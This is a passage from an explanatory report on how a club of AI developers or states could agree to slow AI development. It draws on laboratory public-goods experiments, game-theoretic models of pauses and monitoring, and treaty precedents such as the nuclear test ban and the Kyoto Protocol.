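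A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came from later phases of training. The two models came out almost three years apart but have similar perplexity scores. In the laboratory, the organization asked each member for 20 points, which everybody could count, but AI developers haven't yet agreed on what a contribution is. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how Altman took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

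### Who would have to join?

Amodei's second step amounts to starting with a smaller club of developers in democratic countries. His condition is that China must not overtake them, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) explains. China could meet this condition by joining or by staying far enough behind, which is why he wants export controls and better protection against the theft of models. Anthropic's scaling policy follows the same logic in promising to delay while the company is ahead. The founding game has no such condition because its players have no lead to lose.

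ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China, because Chinese developers partly depend on learning from the outputs of American models and copying methods that American developers have proven. Without this help, they would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might not change much.

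If so, an outsider to an AI club would gain less than Dan does, because he keeps all his points whatever the members do. The argument is stronger for delaying releases than for limiting the computing power companies use for training. ChinaTalk expects such limits to reduce the United States' lead. The argument also depends on uncertain estimates of how much Chinese developers benefit from American ones.

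Other proposals are stricter. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Such a law would bind every developer in the country at once, so no American company would have to trust another, but it would not bind foreign developers. In 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. The draft therefore depends more on those two countries joining than on how many countries join in total.

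It is unclear whether the leading companies would accept even a pause that everyone joined. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if those states joined the pause. Thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, and suspects the answer is no. In that case, Amodei would be like the subjects who voted against the grand organization even when all four players had volunteered.

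## What founding rule does the evidence favour for an AI restraint club?

A club of AI developers or states would face the same basic problem as the founding game, since each party would like the others to hold back while it carries on. But the parties would differ from the four students with 20 points each in the experiments. Some of these differences make a club harder to found and others make it easier, and they also affect which founding rule would work best.

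### How well does the game fit?

If only the United States and China sign, the game is simpler than any version tested in the laboratory, because a partial organization would have a single member. With an MPCR of 0.65 and a running cost of 2 points, a lone member earns 11 points, while two members earn 25 each. If one country stayed out, the other would earn more by not founding the organization alone, so neither can expect to free-ride. This is only a prediction from theory, because the founding experiments all had at least three players.

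If the signatories are developers, there are perhaps six to twelve of them, and the Frankfurt groups of eight and twelve rarely founded an organization. That result may be too pessimistic for AI. The experiment cut each player's return as the group grew, but a developer presumably values avoiding a catastrophe as much when it has eleven rivals as when it has three. Those who refuse would then lose more in a large group than they did in Frankfurt, and people refuse less often when they stand to lose more.

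Governments could also bind their own companies by law, which would reduce the players from many developers to a few states. American developers may need such a law to coordinate a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a plan in which developers use a common auditor and promise to pause certain research if any developer's model fails its tests. Because one company's failure would restrict another's output, the plan could violate antitrust law, but a pause required by law would not.

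Unequal positions make agreement harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that an agreement between two blocs would preserve the current rough balance of power. That suits the leader, but a country that hopes to overtake it has less reason to sign. In the Bonn experiment, the players who gained least from the project accepted an organization far more often when it required less of them. In AI, lighter limits on the laggard would let it catch up, so the leader would be unlikely to offer them. Payments might work better, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes a share of AI's benefits among the incentives for states to sign.

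The subjects could not talk to each other, whereas diplomats can bargain for years, which should help them reach agreement. Detemple and Kosfeld suggest that future research look for ways volunteers could agree to tolerate one or a few outsiders. But the states that negotiated a ban on nuclear tests could talk freely, and their treaty is still not in force thirty years later.

The laboratory groups played 20 identical rounds, so volunteers could refuse an organization in one round and found it in the next. AI development doesn't reset between negotiations. Models become more capable while negotiators wait for the last party to join, and a developer that gets far enough ahead may no longer care whether the others cooperate.

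In the experiments, the computer took the members' points, but members of an AI club could cheat. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower, either of which can secretly resume development. Both join voluntarily and pay for monitoring. If the two countries have the same payoffs, the pause can work when

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

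Here C is what a country earns if both pause, R is what it earns if both race, and T is what it earns by cheating without a response from the other side. w is the shorter of the two countries' response times, in months, and η is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, in expected discoveries per month, and the right side is the most monitoring a country would pay for.

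In Gan's example, C is 2.5, R is 1, T is 3.2, η is 27 and w is 12 months. The left side is 0.032 and the right side is 0.056, so an agreement is possible. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would catch up in 12 months, but computing power keeps growing, so one that cheated after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The left side therefore rises, and after 18.9 months the agreement no longer works. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

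The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but a pause plausibly becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. Deterrence is also a weak standard, because at the lowest level of monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Negotiators also act for other people, while the subjects spent their own points. A legislature or a newly elected government may reject what its negotiators agreed to. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but its Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999. It isn't clear whether negotiators would resent free-riders as much as the subjects did. They don't bear the burden themselves, but their voters or shareholders may object to contributing while others don't.

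### When an outsider can overtake the members

The laboratory differs most from AI development in how an outsider affects the members. In the laboratory, Dan doesn't contribute, but he never makes Anna, Ben and Clara worse off than if he didn't exist. An AI developer that stays out can take customers from those that slow down, and a state that stays out may gain a military advantage over the members. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the risk that falling behind permanently displaces a firm from its market or leaves a nation strategically vulnerable.

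None of the founding experiments includes this kind of harm, so the following example is invented. It uses the 2009 game with four players, an MPCR of 0.65, 20 points each and a running cost of 2, but every member also loses d points for each outsider. With s members, each member earns

0.65 × 20 × s − 2/s − d × (4 − s)

If the players found nothing, each still earns 20, because nobody has slowed down and nobody falls behind.

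| Members | Each earns, d = 0 | Each earns, d = 5 | Each earns, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One | 11 | −4 | −49 |
| Two | 25 | 15 | −15 |
| Three | 38.33 | 33.33 | 18.33 |
| Four | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

The smallest profitable size, s*, is two at d = 0 and three at d = 5. At d = 20, only the grand organization is profitable. An organization of two becomes unprofitable when d exceeds 2.5 points, and an organization of three when d exceeds 18.33 points.

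Suppose that d is 20 and Dan stays out. Anna, Ben and Clara would earn 18.33 points each by going ahead and 20 by refusing, so they refuse even if they care only about their own points. Dan can work this out, so he expects 20 points if he stays out and 51.5 if he joins, and he joins. In the original game, the threat to refuse seemed credible only if the volunteers disliked inequality. Here it is credible even if they don't, so selfish players should found the grand organization.

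A developer that refuses to slow down without its rivals may only fear losing, so its refusal is poor evidence that it cares about fairness. Anthropic's scaling policy, which doesn't promise a delay in a close race with a careless competitor, makes sense for a company that only fears losing, and so does Amodei's condition that China must not overtake the democracies.

Smaller harms can still matter if members dislike inequality. At d = 10, each member of a three-member organization earns 28.33 points, which is clearly better than 20, but Dan still earns 59, so he is further ahead of the members than before. The α at which a member refuses therefore falls from 2.66 to 0.82. With the distribution of α that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, the chance that all three volunteers approve falls from 73 to 22 percent.

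The example also assumes that the players do reasonably well without a club. If an unrestrained race were dangerous enough to be worth only 10 points to each player, three members would prefer their 18.33 points from a partial club even at d = 20. People who expect a catastrophe should therefore be more willing to start a partial club, while those who mainly fear their rivals should insist that those rivals join.

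The harm also depends on who stays out and how long the pause lasts. In Gan's calibration, the follower is six months behind, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower loses that source and needs 12 months to catch up. A leader that slowed down without stopping could stay ahead indefinitely by using about 0.9 percent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. These figures come from a scenario, not measurements, but they suggest that d is close to zero for a short pause with a distant follower outside, and large for a long pause or an equally advanced rival.

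### Would the parties need a club at all?

Most formal models of AI restraint have two players, so they can't show which partial clubs would form. Their predictions differ about what happens without a club. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, accelerating is an actor's best choice whatever its competitors do, as free-riding is in the public goods game.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad they think the catastrophe would be, compared with losing the race:

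- If they think it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and they don't need an agreement.
- If they fear it somewhat less, each wants to pause only if the other does, so they need a reason to trust each other.
- In some cases, the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it.
- If they fear losing more than the catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.

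A pact that required both states to join would be enough in the second case. In the last case, each state would gain by breaking such a pact, so the pact would also need monitoring. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds something similar for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The danger begins when the best model is too capable for current safety knowledge to handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but a form of mutual restraint is, even without a treaty. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium, and a club could perhaps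 help the firms settle on the better one.

In this model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest AI systems, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This supports starting with transparency, which Amodei's first step would provide.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) has the closest match to the founding game's unanimity rule. A new coalition forms only if all its members agree, and each must bear an upfront cost. But the coalition consists of groups that oppose replacing people with AI, not of developers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists how to bring countries into an AI agreement as an open question.

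### Everyone or nothing

Requiring everyone to join works best in a small group where any outsider would do serious harm. In laboratory experiments, groups of six that chose this rule almost always succeeded when every contribution counted. A pact between the United States and China would be similar if both thought they would gain from it.

However, a single holdout would leave the rest without any agreement. When a round failed in the laboratory, participants lost a few points, but the AI race would continue until the last party signed. A holdout becomes more likely as the rule requires more parties, and a club that had to include every developer in the world would probably never start.

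### A small club that grows

A few willing parties can start sooner. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that a club of aligned countries can make decisions more easily. The case for a small club is strongest when its members are well ahead. In Gan's model, two countries that race at full speed face an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27 percent, and a pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, so the second country's pause adds little.

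That result depends heavily on an assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other country's program. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79 percent, because the follower still completes its own development. Gan also finds that some rules that make the leader safer raise the global risk when the follower keeps racing, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up. One such rule is a delay before new models can help with research, much like the waiting period Amodei proposed.

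Laboratory experiments give little reason to expect a small club to grow by itself. In the 2009 experiment with an MPCR of 0.65, volunteers who were willing to go ahead without the fourth player gave him no reason to join. Clubs grew in the 2006 experiment on moving between communities, where only members benefited from members' contributions. An AI club would have to offer its members a similar advantage, perhaps through access to chips, models or trade. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on pressure as well, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions against actors that work towards superintelligence.

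*International Institutions for Advanced AI* also warns that an early club may make it harder to enlist other countries later. Those countries would have had no part in writing its rules, and the *Global Times* already sees Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

A club whose members share research could speed up the race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a race in which any two competitors can make a deal that raises the value of both their projects. Each competitor deploys its AI when its project's value crosses a threshold, so the deal brings deployment forward. Cooperation then harms society unless the partners have to pay for the risk they create. A restraint club would therefore have to limit its members' development as well as pool their knowledge.

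A low entry threshold makes it easy for a club to start without the parties that matter. The Council of Europe's convention on AI takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them Council members, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). None of the five has to be a leading AI power. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from a Berlin think tank, counts the absence of major AI actors such as China among the treaty's weaknesses. Their absence may not matter much for a convention that concerns human rights more than the pace of development, but it would matter a lot for a pause.

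### Conditional promises and stages

A party can also promise to hold back if certain others do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains why this is more powerful than an unconditional promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, promising to cooperate only if the other player does gives that player a reason to cooperate, which an unconditional promise does not. Several such promises can add up to a joint agreement. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each promised to slow down when the other two did, they would be bound as if they had signed one contract.

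Promises of this kind need clear terms that rivals can check. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors lacks such terms, because Anthropic alone judges whether a competitor is careful. The promises must also not leave every developer waiting for another to go first.

Stages let the parties begin with less demanding steps, such as inspections and incident reports. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts with transparency and builds up to full restrictions, partly because governments aren't yet willing to accept those. Early steps can also make later ones easier. In Gan's example, cheaper monitoring extends the period in which a pause can hold, and a verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research extends it from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

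The laboratory evidence for asking less at first is weak. In Magdeburg, halving the members' duty attracted no extra members. Detemple and Kosfeld conclude from the later version of that study that, in groups of ten, letting members choose a lower duty doesn't improve on a full one. The Hamburg groups that could fall back on a weaker rule were less likely to succeed at the stricter one. The founders of an AI agreement should therefore not announce a weaker deal that will follow if the first one fails. Rules that become stricter in stages don't have this problem, but they take time, and outsiders keep developing AI in the meantime.

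### Naming the parties that matter

An agreement can also be written to take effect only once certain parties have joined, leaving everyone else free to join or not. Two treaties show how much depends on which parties are required.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, can't take effect until 180 days after 44 named "nuclear capable" states have all signed and ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). It had 178 ratifications as of April 2026 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*), but it is still not in force (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026) because some of the 44 haven't ratified it.

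According to the declaration of a 2025 conference on the treaty, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 35 of the 44 required ratifications are in place and nine are still missing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation names North Korea, India and Pakistan, which haven't signed, and the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified. The ninth is Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The other parties never lowered the entry requirement in thirty years, so its threat remained, but it didn't bring the holdouts in.

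The Kyoto Protocol set numerical thresholds for taking effect and did not require any particular country to join. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, it needed at least 55 parties, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. According to the German Environment Agency, enough countries ratified early on, but their share of emissions was too small. After the United States withdrew, Russia's 17 percent became vital, according to UN News' *UN’s Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005). Russia ratified in November 2004, which raised the share from roughly 45 to 61.6 percent, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. It remains in force, but its last emission targets ended in 2020.

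Kyoto's emissions threshold allowed the treaty to take effect without the largest emitter, whereas the nuclear test ban needs every country on its list. But a threshold like Kyoto's would be dangerous for AI. A club that required, for example, 55 percent of the world's advanced AI chips could take effect without a close rival, and its members might then be worse off than with no club. Kyoto's threshold also made Russia's ratification decisive, which let Russia demand something in return.

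The test ban suggests keeping the list short. The table shows the chance that every named party joins if each decides independently.

| Named parties | Each joins with 90% probability | Each joins with 98% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 96% |
| 6 | 53% | 89% |
| 12 | 28% | 78% |
| 44 | 1% | 41% |

Parties to a real treaty watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. Russia's withdrawal shows that one refusal can cause another, but a signature can also encourage other states to sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* predicts that other states would have a strong incentive to sign an agreement if the United States and China adopted it.

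The evidence favors a short list of named parties that all have to join, fixed before anybody commits. In small laboratory groups, a fixed requirement did at least as well as a vote after the count. Keeping the list short also avoids making the club depend on parties whose absence would do little harm. A party belongs on the list if the others would rather have no agreement than go ahead without that party. In the invented example, that means any player whose absence makes each member lose more than 18.33 points.

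The list would depend on the kind of restraint. For a delay of a few weeks or months, it might contain only the leading American developers, because their Chinese rivals are too far behind to overtake them in that time. For a pause of several years, it would have to include China. Verification would have to be ready before such a pause began, and some of the parties on the list might still refuse to join.

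The list can also become outdated if a country that was far behind catches up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this a likely reason for members to leave, and recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond to an outsider that had just begun to build one. This right limits how much an outsider can harm the members, which makes it safer to start without everyone. However, a member that simply wanted to resume the race could also use it to leave, and wouldn't have to wait long.
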